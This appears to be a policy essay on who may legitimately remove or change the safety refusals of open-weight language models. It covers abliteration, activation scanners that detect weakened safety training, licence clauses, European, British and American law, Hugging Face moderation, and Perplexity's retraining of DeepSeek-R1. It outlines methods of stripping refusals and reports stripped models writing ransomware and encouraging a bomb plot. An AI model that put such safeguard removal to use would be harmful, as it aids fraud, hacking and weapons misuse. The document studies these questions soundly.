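People may be able to detect a change afterwards even if nobody can prevent it. The simplest way is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but even harmless compression changes it.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for signs of weakened safety training in a model's activations. The scanner gives the model pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse, and measures how differently the model processes them. The difference is usually large in safety-trained models and often shrinks when someone removes the refusals. A second check compares the model with a trusted copy of the original. A scan takes less than a minute.

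Messenger tried this on 14 models, and the first check classified 10 of them correctly. It missed an abliterated version of Google's Gemma, which the second check caught. Both checks missed DarkIdol, an uncensored version of Llama that answered nearly all of 20 harmful prompts. The scanner also flagged Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which is labeled as an ordinary model but answered 95% of the prompts. The flag was a useful warning about the model's behavior, but it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with it.

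A hospital could use such a scan to check that a file labelled as ordinary Llama still has its safety training. But the result wouldn't show who had changed a model or whether they had good reason to. The scan might flag a security firm's fine-tune because some of the test prompts concern malware, yet pass a model that a fraudster had altered with DarkIdol's method.

To judge whether a change was justified, people need to know who asked for it, what it was for and how it was tested. A hospital's safety board could record this and the hash of the version it approved. Staff could then use the hash to check that the model on the ward was the one the board had reviewed, and an outsider who questioned the change could examine the record.

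## What do licences, laws and hosting platforms allow?

A hospital that keeps a good record of its changes still has to satisfy the developer's licence, the law where it operates and, if it publishes the altered model, the site that hosts the file. These rules apply different tests, so the same change can pass one and fail another. One licence's test is whether the hospital replaced the safeguard it removed. The test in European law is mainly how much computing the change took, and in Hugging Face's policy it is mainly what the altered model is for.

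### Which licences let people remove refusals?

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires that users be free to modify a system "for any purpose, including to change its output", and to use and share it without asking permission. A refusal is an output, so a licence that forbade removing refusals would not meet the definition. The definition isn't law, and a developer who ignores it mainly loses a good claim to call the model open source.

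Most open-weight models don't meet the definition, because it also requires the training code and a detailed description of the training data. OpenAI published neither for the gpt-oss models, but their licence, Apache 2.0, gives users much the same freedom to modify them. Anyone who distributes a changed file must mark it prominently as changed. A technician who published a franker version of gpt-oss would therefore have to state that she had altered the files, but not what she had altered or why. If the hospital didn't distribute the model, it wouldn't have to disclose the changes.

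Meta attaches an acceptable use policy to the licence for its Llama models. Most of the policy restricts what people do with a model, forbidding uses such as fraud, malware and military work. Since Llama 3.2 it has also forbidden people to remove safety measures intentionally. On its face, that covers the technician who relaxes a few clinical refusals on purpose, however good her reasons, but not a colleague who weakens the same refusals by accident while teaching the model abbreviations.

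NVIDIA has changed its position on weakening guardrails several times. In June 2024, the conditions for use in the open model licence from NVIDIA (2024) didn't mention safeguards. By April 2025, NVIDIA had added a clause that automatically ended a user's rights if they weakened a guardrail. In October, NVIDIA (2025) added an exception for users who replaced the guardrail with a comparable one. The newer Open Model Agreement from NVIDIA (2026) has no such clause.

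| NVIDIA's terms | What happens if a user weakens a guardrail |
|---|---|
| Open model licence, June 2024 | Nothing in the conditions for use |
| Open model licence, April 2025 | The user's rights end automatically |
| Open model licence, October 2025 | The user's rights end unless a "substantially similar" guardrail, suited to the user's purpose, is in place |
| Open Model Agreement, April 2026 | Nothing |

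So the clause still applies to some models but not others. The 2026 agreement contains no statement that it replaces the older licence, and users have to check which terms came with their model. VentureBeat's *Nvidia's new open weights Nemotron 3 Super* describes a model released under the October 2025 licence, including its safeguard clauses. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), the page for a model released that August, lists a different licence, OpenMDW 1.1. A separate NVIDIA community licence prohibits getting round guardrails.

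The October 2025 clause comes close to describing who may legitimately change a model's refusals. If the hospital relaxes its model's refusals about doses, then adds a filter that lets doctors but not visitors ask about them, it has a good argument that its licence continues, because it has replaced one safeguard with another that fits its work. A hobbyist who abliterates the model and uploads it without replacing the refusals with another safeguard can't make that argument.

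The wording is open to dispute. It covers a guardrail "contained in the Model" and lists guardrails with encryption and login checks, which are separate, identifiable mechanisms. It is unclear whether a refusal trained into the model's weights counts. The replacement must also be "substantially similar" to the original and appropriate for the user's purpose. The hospital wants a guardrail that allows some of what the old one blocked, so making it more appropriate also makes it less similar to the original.

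The clause doesn't mention intention either, so it covers anyone who reduces a guardrail's efficacy, even by accident. Under the April 2025 wording, if trained refusals count as guardrails, the hospital could have lost its right to use the model by training it on abbreviations. Meta's policy would forbid the deliberate clinical change but not this accidental one. NVIDIA's October 2025 licence would allow the deliberate change with a suitable filter, but an accidental change that nobody had noticed would breach it.

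The 2026 agreement gives modifiers an irrevocable licence, but they must cover NVIDIA's losses if a third party makes a claim over their use of the model. If a patient sued NVIDIA over advice from the hospital's altered version, the hospital would have to pay. The October 2025 licence has a similar term.

These conditions are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. A developer can sue a company it can identify, but it is unlikely to find out what a fraudster did on his own laptop. It is also unsettled whether weights need a licence. The Open Source Initiative says they "may be free by their nature" and expects the position to become clearer as courts consider it. If weights are free, a guardrail clause might bind only people who had agreed to it as a contract. Users with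 lawyers and a reputation to lose, such as the hospital and the security firm, are the most likely to obey these terms.

### How much computing counts as a new model in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act puts duties, such as keeping technical documentation, on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider, in principle, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The indicative test is whether the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

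A rough calculation shows how far away that is. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens the model is trained on. Someone who fine-tunes the whole of an existing model has the same *N*, which cancels out:

share of original computing ≈ tokens used in the modification ÷ tokens used in the original training

If the developer trained the model on one trillion tokens, a modifier would have to use more than 333 billion to become a provider.

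| Modification | Tokens | Share of the original computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 questions and answers of 500 tokens each | 5 million | 0.0005% |
| The biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models | 300 million | 0.03% |
| The Commission's threshold | 333 billion | 33.3% |

Abliteration involves no training, so it measures almost zero on this scale. Modifiers often can't find out how much computing the original model took. In that case, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure of a third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Reaching even the lower figure would mean training a model with 8 billion weights on nearly 700 billion tokens.

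*The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore seems right that people can remove refusals while staying far below the threshold. But the threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it took. The amount of computing is a sensible guide to whether someone has made a model more capable, which usually takes a lot of training, but a poor guide to whether they have made it more willing to help with a crime. Even a modifier who became a provider would have duties only for the modification.

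The EU mainly addresses the problem through the original developer. According to Özcan and colleagues, its voluntary code of practice accepts that developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, so it encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people downstream. That gives the hospital better information about the model it is changing, but doesn't settle whether the hospital may change it.

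Modifiers are more likely to fall under the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which the EU is phasing in. These rules cover whole products built for sensitive purposes, such as some medical software, rather than just the models inside them. Under Article 25, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. If the hospital built its franker model into a tool that helped decide treatment, it could have to do extensive testing and record-keeping, and medical-device law might also apply.

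A hobbyist who abliterated the same model and uploaded it would not have built a medical tool, so they would probably have none of these duties. This makes some sense, since a bad medical tool can kill patients. But it means that European AI law imposes heavy duties on a hospital that removes three refusals for its own wards, while requiring almost nothing of someone who removes all of them for the public.

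### A British proposal to name the testers

British law makes it a crime to create or possess indecent images of children, including images made with AI. Testing whether a model will produce them has therefore been legally dangerous, even for someone who wants to prevent it. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise chosen bodies to test models this way. The government mentioned AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Authorised testers could also check models for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

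None of the licences names people in this way. Under the proposal, the test is permissible only if a minister approved the tester beforehand. If an authorised charity and an unauthorised one put identical prompts to identical models, for equally good reasons, only the unauthorised charity would risk prosecution. Prior approval suits this subject because very few people have an honest reason to run the test, and a tester's mistake could itself create illegal material.

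The bill also contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating child sexual abuse images. Because the offence includes adapting, someone could commit it by changing an open-weight model before anyone had used it. Few of the other rules discussed here apply to the change itself. The offence covers only tools made or adapted for the purpose of creating such images, so it would not apply to the technician who makes a text model franker about medicines.

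To find out what a criminal could do with an open-weight model, an authorised tester would first have to strip its safeguards, as OpenAI did in its biology tests. Besides permission to enter prompts, the tester would need permission to alter the model and to hold the altered version, at least briefly, even though possessing it would be a crime for almost anyone else.

### What does the American executive order cover?

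President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention open weights or people who modify models. It tells officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can show the government their most capable models before release. The government would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

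The order also states that this part of it gives no authority to require a licence for developing, publishing or distributing new AI models. An uncensored version of an existing model is arguably a new model. If so, this part of the order gives officials no basis for requiring its maker to get permission before publishing it.

The government finalised the framework in August but had still not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites several unnamed people who attended briefings as saying that the framework applies only to closed models and expressly places no restriction on open models once they are released. A developer that plans to publish its weights is therefore outside the review, and so is anyone who later changes them.

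That may change, as officials told companies at a meeting in August that they were considering whether to include open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. Including them would let the government see the weights before release, when a developer can still decide not to publish them. It wouldn't by itself create any rule for someone who later downloads and modifies them.

Under the order, officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". A rural hospital might therefore get access to a closed model that handles attack material, in which case it would not need to modify an open one.

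For everybody else, the order focuses on crime. It directs the attorney general to prioritize using existing laws to prosecute people who use AI to break into or damage computers. That includes someone who breaks into a hospital's network with an unmodified model, but not someone who abliterates a model and never attacks anything. Federal wire fraud law covers the fraudster's scam calls whatever model he uses, but the order's priority may not, because he may not need to access any computer illegally.

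### Where does Hugging Face draw the line?

Hugging Face can decide much faster than a court or ministry what happens to an altered model. Its content policy dates from April 2025. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, shows no change to the text by late October 2026.

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the two bans in the policy that bear directly on models for hacking. One covers content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to systems or devices, and the other covers content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Neither ban mentions refusals. A model with its refusals removed will write malware more readily, but it will also answer medical questions and write murder scenes more readily, so it is hard to call it "designed" for an attack on that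 basis alone.

Another clause requires uploaders to take appropriate steps beforehand to minimise the risk of people using their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas indexes it as a rule for Australian users, and both terms come from Australian online-safety law. The rule is demanding for anyone who uploads an abliterated model, since abliteration usually weakens refusals on these subjects. A narrow change that left those refusals intact would comply much more easily.

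Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other content as the technology develops, with consent as a "core value", according to a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, the company explains that this means users' consent to what they see and to how others represent them. This standard is fairly clear for a model that makes fake pictures of a real person, who either agreed or didn't. It gives almost no guidance on a text model that explains malware, because the model depicts nobody and the people it might harm are unknown when someone uploads it.

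In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had labelled as abliterated for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that many similar models were still available in November. The removed model's maker still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different account described its GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity, and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what people type. That model seems to break the policy at least as plainly as the one Hugging Face removed. The company didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others.

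One unexplained removal doesn't establish what rule Hugging Face follows. Perhaps somebody reported that model and nobody reported the rest. Reporting is easy, and according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, a report on a repository opens a public discussion. The site was criticised earlier for hosting tools that make sexual deepfakes. Its head of communications told Transformer, in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that staff are always looking for violations, including those that users report, but she didn't answer when asked whether the company was acting on its own initiative or waiting for reports.

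If Hugging Face did act because of the label, the maker could publish the same file as "unrestricted" and let buyers work out the rest. Enforcing a rule mainly through descriptions would therefore encourage uploaders to leave out useful information. A security firm searching for a model to use in authorised attacks needs to know what the model is for, and a hospital needs to know what to avoid.

Hugging Face has been inconsistent before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder, who removed one of the models himself, objected to models made for "political purposes" and to impersonation without consent. Both objections also apply to the Biden models. Hugging Face was blocked in China at the time and called the block regrettable.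 The case involved voice models, not refusals, but it is a reason to be wary of leaving political refusals to a host's judgment.

Uploaders have some protection. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a host to tell an affected uploader why it removed something, and uploaders can complain to the host about a decision or take it to a certified dispute body. A fraudster is unlikely to appeal, but a security firm that had a legitimate model removed might well do so, and would have a better case if it could show what it had changed and how it had tested the result.

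NVIDIA is acquiring Hugging Face, which makes the policy even more awkward. NVIDIA wrote the October 2025 licence, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose makers removed the safeguards without replacing them. If any of these models derive from NVIDIA models under that licence, NVIDIA could treat their makers' rights as ended and continue to host the files.

### Should hosts and inference providers have duties?

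Some counter-terrorism specialists want legal duties to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the sites that store models and the companies that run them. Inference providers such as Abliteration.ai, which run models for paying customers, would have to make proportionate checks on anyone using a stripped model on a large scale. Hugging Face's executives have taken a different view, at least for deepfake pornography, and wrote in *Teen Vogue* that responsibility lies with "society as a whole".

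The usual objection to duties on hosts is that copies survive elsewhere. This happened when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people, which some users had been using to make pornography. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and put them up again on Hugging Face.

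Civitai acted because payment processors put pressure on it, not because of a law or a licence. These companies have no published view about what a language model should refuse, but a site that depends on card payments may have to put their wishes ahead of anyone else's.

The Civitai case shows that a ban by one host achieves little if a larger host accepts the files. It is weaker evidence that a duty on all the large hosts at once would achieve little. The archiving also took organisation and advance warning, so a sudden removal would have left fewer copies of the obscure models, though probably plenty of the popular ones, which redistributors copy many times.

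Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's refusals themselves, but he still sees a difference between that and offering stripped models to everyone. Someone who would have searched for "uncensored" may not join a private forum to find the same file. A curious teenager is more likely to give up than a professional criminal, but so is a harm-reduction charity that relied on someone else's altered model because it had no engineers.

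Duties on inference providers would work differently because they concern running a model, not the file itself. GLM-5.3 is so large that a criminal who wants a stripped version will probably have to rent it or the machines to run it on. The provider has the customer's account and payment record and can cut the customer off, so it has some of the control that a closed model's developer has. A fraudster who needs only fluent scam scripts can avoid providers by running a small compressed model at home. The duties would therefore do most against hacking and other misuse where the biggest models have an advantage.

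They would also burden honest customers, such as a hospital that wants no record kept of its prompts. A provider would need a standard for deciding whom to accept. It could recognise a hospital by its registration and perhaps a security firm by its contracts, but a novelist, an independent researcher or a small charity might have no document to send. A cautious provider that faced penalties for serving the wrong customer but none for refusing a legitimate one would probably turn them away.

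## Who should have the authority to change refusals?

Licences, laws and hosts determine what people are allowed to do to a model, but not who should make those rules. The hospital and the fraudster are an easy case, because almost everyone sides with the hospital. A harder case is R1 1776, the version of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity retrained in early 2025 to answer questions that China censors.

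### How did Perplexity change DeepSeek-R1?

R1 often refused questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answered with the Communist Party's position. According to eWeek, Perplexity's team said it couldn't use R1's reasoning without first dealing with these responses. One of the team's examples was a question about Taiwan and Nvidia's share price, which an investor might well ask.

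According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity's team identified about 300 censored subjects and built a system to detect them in several languages. It used this system to collect 40,000 prompts that had previously triggered censored responses, then trained R1 on new answers. Perplexity reported that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts of the work, but it hasn't disclosed where they came from. This is a significant gap because outsiders can't check how Perplexity chose the answers. Abliteration only suppresses a model's refusals, whereas Perplexity also taught R1 what to say about Taiwan.

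Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples. Human annotators and AI judges assessed how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and reports that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as the original's.

Microsoft later made its own version of R1, called MAI-DS-R1. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft compared it with R1 and R1 1776 on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages. R1 1776 responded to 99.1% of them and MAI-DS-R1 to 99.3%, both more than twice the original's rate. The researchers also found R1 1776's answers less relevant, and Microsoft's model page, *MAI-DS-R1*, reports that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at mathematics problems in Chinese. These criticisms come from a competitor, and one of Microsoft's AI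 models graded the relevance of the answers. The 99.1% is more convincing, because Microsoft had no reason to exaggerate how often Perplexity's model responded.

A third check found refusals that Perplexity had missed. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) wrote the opening of a model's answer so that it would go on to name sensitive topics. They then tested whether it refused requests about each topic, and used those topics to find more, rather than relying on a fixed list of questions. They tested a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. At full precision it refused none of the politically sensitive topics they looked at, but a compressed copy refused ten groups of them.

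This was surprising because compression usually has little effect on refusals. The problem also affected customers, because Perplexity's API was running a compressed version. A Perplexity engineer confirmed the cause, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

### Where did the original refusals come from?

Chinese law probably explains these refusals. Article 4 of the country's 2023 rules on generative AI requires services to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, according to Sidley's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

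More detailed standards support these rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a national standard that took effect in November 2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). That was too late to shape R1, but the standard builds on a technical document that CSET dates to February 2024. The contents list of what appears to be that document includes a bank of questions for testing whether a model refuses to answer. CSET (2025) thinks the standards reflect Chinese leaders' concern about output that the party finds objectionable, but it is unclear how closely companies follow them.

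This doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse because the law required it. Rager and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish deliberate training from behavior that a model learns from its data. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. According to a translation published by ETO, they exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. DeepSeek's weights therefore carried the refusals to many people whom the law didn't cover, including Perplexity's customers in America.

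### Was R1 1776 a correction or an attack?

The answer depends on whose policy applies. Perplexity's change violated the policy behind R1's refusals but followed Perplexity's own. Researchers' descriptions of the change differ in the same way. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, calls R1 1776 an advance towards unbiased models, while Wallace and colleagues mention it as an example of what a malicious actor might do to a model's refusals. An official who enforces Article 4 and a historian of modern China could agree on every measurement of the model and still disagree about whether Perplexity repaired or damaged it.

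To settle a disagreement about a model's refusals, people would have to agree on who is entitled to set the policy. The candidates are the developer, the person who holds a copy of the model, the deployer, and the public acting through law. A fifth view is that nobody has standing authority, so people should judge each change by its effects.

### Should the developer decide?

A developer knows things about its model that nobody else does. It chose the training data, saw which safeguards failed in testing, and may know that an apparently pointless refusal guards against something dangerous. Other people often misjudge what a change will do. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident, and the abliterated models that Fafuła tested were more optimistic about share prices than the originals, which few people would have thought to check. The developer can also consider everyone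 who might use the model, while a hospital sees only how its own staff and patients use it.

If only the developer may change a model's refusals, then R1 1776 counts as an attack. DeepSeek's R1 refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, and Perplexity overrode that refusal when it made R1 1776 from it. DeepSeek may understand R1 better than anyone, but that doesn't help it decide whether a reader in Chicago should be able to ask about Chinese history.

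Its defenders can't use R1's permissive licence to distinguish Perplexity from the fraudster, because DeepSeek gave both of them the same permission. They would do better to limit the developer's authority to what it knows about. DeepSeek would then have the final say on whether an edit made R1 more dangerous, but not on which political views R1 should express. I think most supporters would want this limit, though somebody other than the developer would have to enforce it. The Chinese government treats some political speech as a security matter, so a Chinese developer might not accept that the limit excluded anything.

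The smaller R1 1776 raises a further problem because it had three developers. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-weight model by retraining Meta's Llama 3.3, and Perplexity then retrained the result. Rager and colleagues found that Llama answered questions on nearly all of the politically sensitive topics that DeepSeek's version refused. If authority belongs to the original developer, DeepSeek was the first to override Meta's choices, and Perplexity moved the model back toward them. Giving authority to the latest developer instead would let anyone acquire it by changing the model.

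Some developers keep the authority to change refusals by not publishing the weights of their most capable models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives vetted organisations early access to its cybersecurity models but not to the weights, according to The Next Web. This approach gives up the benefits of an open-weight model.

### Should whoever holds the copy decide?

In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models, accepts that a popular public chatbot should resist dangerous questions. He gives four reasons why people should also be able to have models that don't.

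His first reason is that many open models learned their refusals from ChatGPT's answers, which he thinks reflect American popular culture and a progressive political bias. He argues that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each have a model that suits them. This is a good argument for R1 1776, since Perplexity's customers had no reason to accept the Communist Party's account of Taiwan. It also supports leaving R1 unchanged for anyone who prefers that account.

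The second is that refusals obstruct legitimate uses, such as novels with evil characters, erotic role-play and curiosity. Hartford argues that wanting to know how a bomb works is completely different from building one. He is right, but the model cannot distinguish a curious user from one who intends to build a bomb.

Hartford's third reason is ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares a model to his toaster, car, lighter and knife. The comparison works well for the novelist who alters a copy at home, but less well when other people are at risk. A car's owner may not drive it on a public road with the brakes removed, because other people use the road. Ownership also can't justify publishing an altered model, since the people who download it will run it on their own computers.

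The fourth is technical. Hartford wants people to be able to combine whatever values and refusals they like, and says they need to start from a model that has none. Microsoft's version of R1 is some evidence against this. Microsoft trained R1, with its existing refusals intact, on about 350,000 examples concerning blocked topics and 110,000 concerning safety. The new model answered nearly all of the political questions but refused to reproduce a song's lyrics or write a script for a romance scam. The original R1 and R1 1776 complied with both requests, adding disclaimers to the scam script. Microsoft therefore removed some refusals and added others without first removing them all.

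Hartford made his early models by deleting refusals and "biased answers" from the training data. One reader commented that anyone who tries to remove bias may replace it with their own. The same objection applies to Perplexity's undisclosed answers about China. Hartford later published a rebuttal of his essay that he had asked GPT-4 to write. He thought both sides had a point but that his own argument was stronger and "of course, correct".

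Philipp Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, makes a more political case. He told NPR that AI is an information system much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. He described an abliterated model to Stokel-Walker as an "answering machine". His main concern is that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their position will become permanent. He is therefore trying to ensure that people can still get Heretic if the large hosting sites remove abliterated models.

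The worry about power is plausible. Individual researchers can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, for example, though established companies can. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) similarly expects government licensing to concentrate power and possibly reverse some of the gains of the Enlightenment. But giving everyone an unrestricted model wouldn't make them equally powerful, because a large company or a state can run thousands of copies, while someone with a laptop can run only one small model.

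The comparison with a search engine is weaker, because a list of search results doesn't encourage the user as a model can. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counter-terrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that he was more worried about encouragement than information. He has seen abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a bomb plot, and he fears what this might do to someone with no other company. He gave no figure for how often it happens.

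The fraudster is the hardest case for this view, because he holds a copy too. Hartford answers that people are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are for what they do with a knife, so the fraudster may edit his model but may not cheat anyone. This position is coherent, and we treat telephones and email in much the same way. But it depends on punishment after the event, and a victim may never get her money back even if the police find the fraudster. Many people would accept that for scam scripts in return for the freedom to alter their own models. They would find it much harder to accept for help with a biological weapon, because no later punishment could be adequate.

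### Should the deployer decide?

The deployer knows who will use the model and what for. A hospital can relax refusals about drug doses for its doctors and keep them for visitors. Neither the developer nor a legislature could sensibly arrange that from a distance. If the hospital gets this wrong, patients can complain to it and perhaps sue it. Microsoft leaves some of these decisions to deployers, warning on its R1 model's page that answers about Chinese politics may conflict with local law and that operators must comply with local rules.

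R1 1776 supports this view fairly well. Perplexity ran the model for paying customers, so outsiders who found that the service still censored answers could report the problem to a company able to fix it. When an anonymous account uploads an abliterated model, outsiders may have nobody to contact.

But Perplexity also published the weights. Hugging Face has recorded about 57,000 downloads of R1 1776 in one month, and Perplexity isn't accountable for what those copies do. Many people who publish uncensored models don't deploy them at all, so a rule that gives deployers authority doesn't cover them. The rule would also give authority to the fraudster, who deploys his own copy and makes sure nobody can hold him accountable.

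A supporter would reply that authority comes from being accountable, so the fraudster never had any. That seems right, and it explains why a hospital with a safety board has a better claim than a technician acting alone. But on this view, nobody has authority in the cases where people most want someone to have it.

Liability is also less certain than this argument requires. According to Help Net Security, a review of the Hugging Face break-in by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found the law on autonomous systems unsettled around the world. OpenAI and Hugging Face ended their dispute by having Hugging Face join OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, which left open who would pay next time. The law on medical negligence is much older and clearer, so the case for deployer authority is stronger in a hospital than in a start-up that runs autonomous agents.

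### Should the public decide through law?

The best argument for deciding through law is that a legislature can consider people whose only connection with a model is that someone may use it to harm them. If only the people who train, download or deploy the model have a say, nobody represents a woman who loses her savings to a scam call made with it.

In political philosophy, the all-affected principle holds that the people a decision affects should have a say in it. This is why a council consults residents before it approves a factory. The principle doesn't give each person a veto, because one objector could then block every change. In many versions, people with more at stake get more say, so a hospital's patients would count for more than its software supplier in a decision about its model's refusals.

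The principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them is hard to apply because it is hard to tell whom a decision affects. Anyone in the world might download a model or receive a scam call written with its help, so the principle could give everybody a say over every upload. A narrower version gives a say only to the people a rule binds, which for the rules behind R1's refusals means people in mainland China. The broader version also includes people in Taiwan, who have an interest in how a model with users around the world describes their country, but Chinese lawmakers would not consult them as equals.

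China's rules are also the hardest case for the view that authority comes from law, because they are legally binding and can require the refusals that Perplexity removed. If law alone confers authority, a Chinese company that offered the public something like R1 1776 would be acting illegitimately, and so would the government's critics who used it.

Most supporters would answer that a law has this authority only if the people it affects had a real part in making it and can challenge it. People in China can't vote out the government that wrote these rules. On this view R1 1776 can be a correction even where it is illegal, but then legality doesn't determine whether a change is a correction. A democratic majority could also pass a bad law, such as one requiring models to refuse questions about abortion, and outvote the people who most needed answers. Supporters therefore usually want some rights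 that no vote can remove, such as access to political and medical information.

The all-affected principle can also work on a smaller scale. A hospital could put patients on the board that reviews changes to its model, giving a say to the people those changes affect most. A board like this wouldn't help the victims of a model that somebody shares anonymously, whose only way to have a say may be through the law.

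### What did the July 2026 dispute settle?

In July 2026, American companies argued publicly about how far the government should control open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports then emerged that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July, according to PPC Land, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights.

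Microsoft hosts a later copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with well over 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Perplexity. The signatories want customers to be able to adapt models to their own needs and keep control of their data, which is close to the case for letting holders and deployers change refusals. They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that open models let more people find flaws and build safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask for protections against "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions.

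Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed that open weights increase access and competition and give customers more control.

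He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His main example was that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

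Both sides have money at stake. The Next Web reports one critic's claim that open weights compete with Anthropic's commercial strategy, and several of the letter's signatories sell the chips and computing that people need to run open models. These interests justify checking both sides' claims but not dismissing them.

The dispute was about whether to release models, and neither document says who may change a model's refusals afterwards. But the two sides disagree about whether the public should act before or after harm occurs, which matters for that question. If the signatories' standard applied to modifiers, people could change refusals until someone demonstrated that this was doing damage. That seems right for R1 1776 and perhaps for scam scripts. It is a poor standard for a pandemic, because the damage could be demonstrated only after the pandemic had begun. Amodei's tests come early enough,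 but for an open-weight model they would have to include versions with the refusals removed, because somebody will make them.

### Could people judge each change by its effects?

Perhaps nobody needs standing authority, and each change should be judged by what it does. On this view, R1 1776 was a good change because it gave people answers about history and politics, and the fraudster's was a bad one because it helped him defraud people. We don't have to decide whether Perplexity counts as a developer, a holder or a deployer. The same standard applies to a careless hospital and a considerate hobbyist, and it would allow someone with no official position to correct a refusal that everyone in charge had got wrong.

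People have to decide before they know the effects. Perplexity tested R1 1776 more thoroughly than most modifiers would, but didn't notice what the model's compressed version refused. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that the model could exploit known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Those results show what a stripped copy could do, but not how many attackers and security testers will download it.

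A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a published change helps *N* honest people, each of whom gains a benefit worth *b*, and raises the probability of a disaster costing *D* by *p*. The change does more good than harm if:

*N* × *b* > *p* × *D*

To use invented figures, if 10,000 people each gain £10 from a change and the disaster would cost £1 billion, the change is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of the disaster by less than 1 in 10,000. Nobody can estimate the effect of one upload that precisely. This is a problem for refusals about biology or serious hacking. It is much less of a problem for R1 1776, because honest answers about Tiananmen Square are unlikely to lead to a disaster on that scale.

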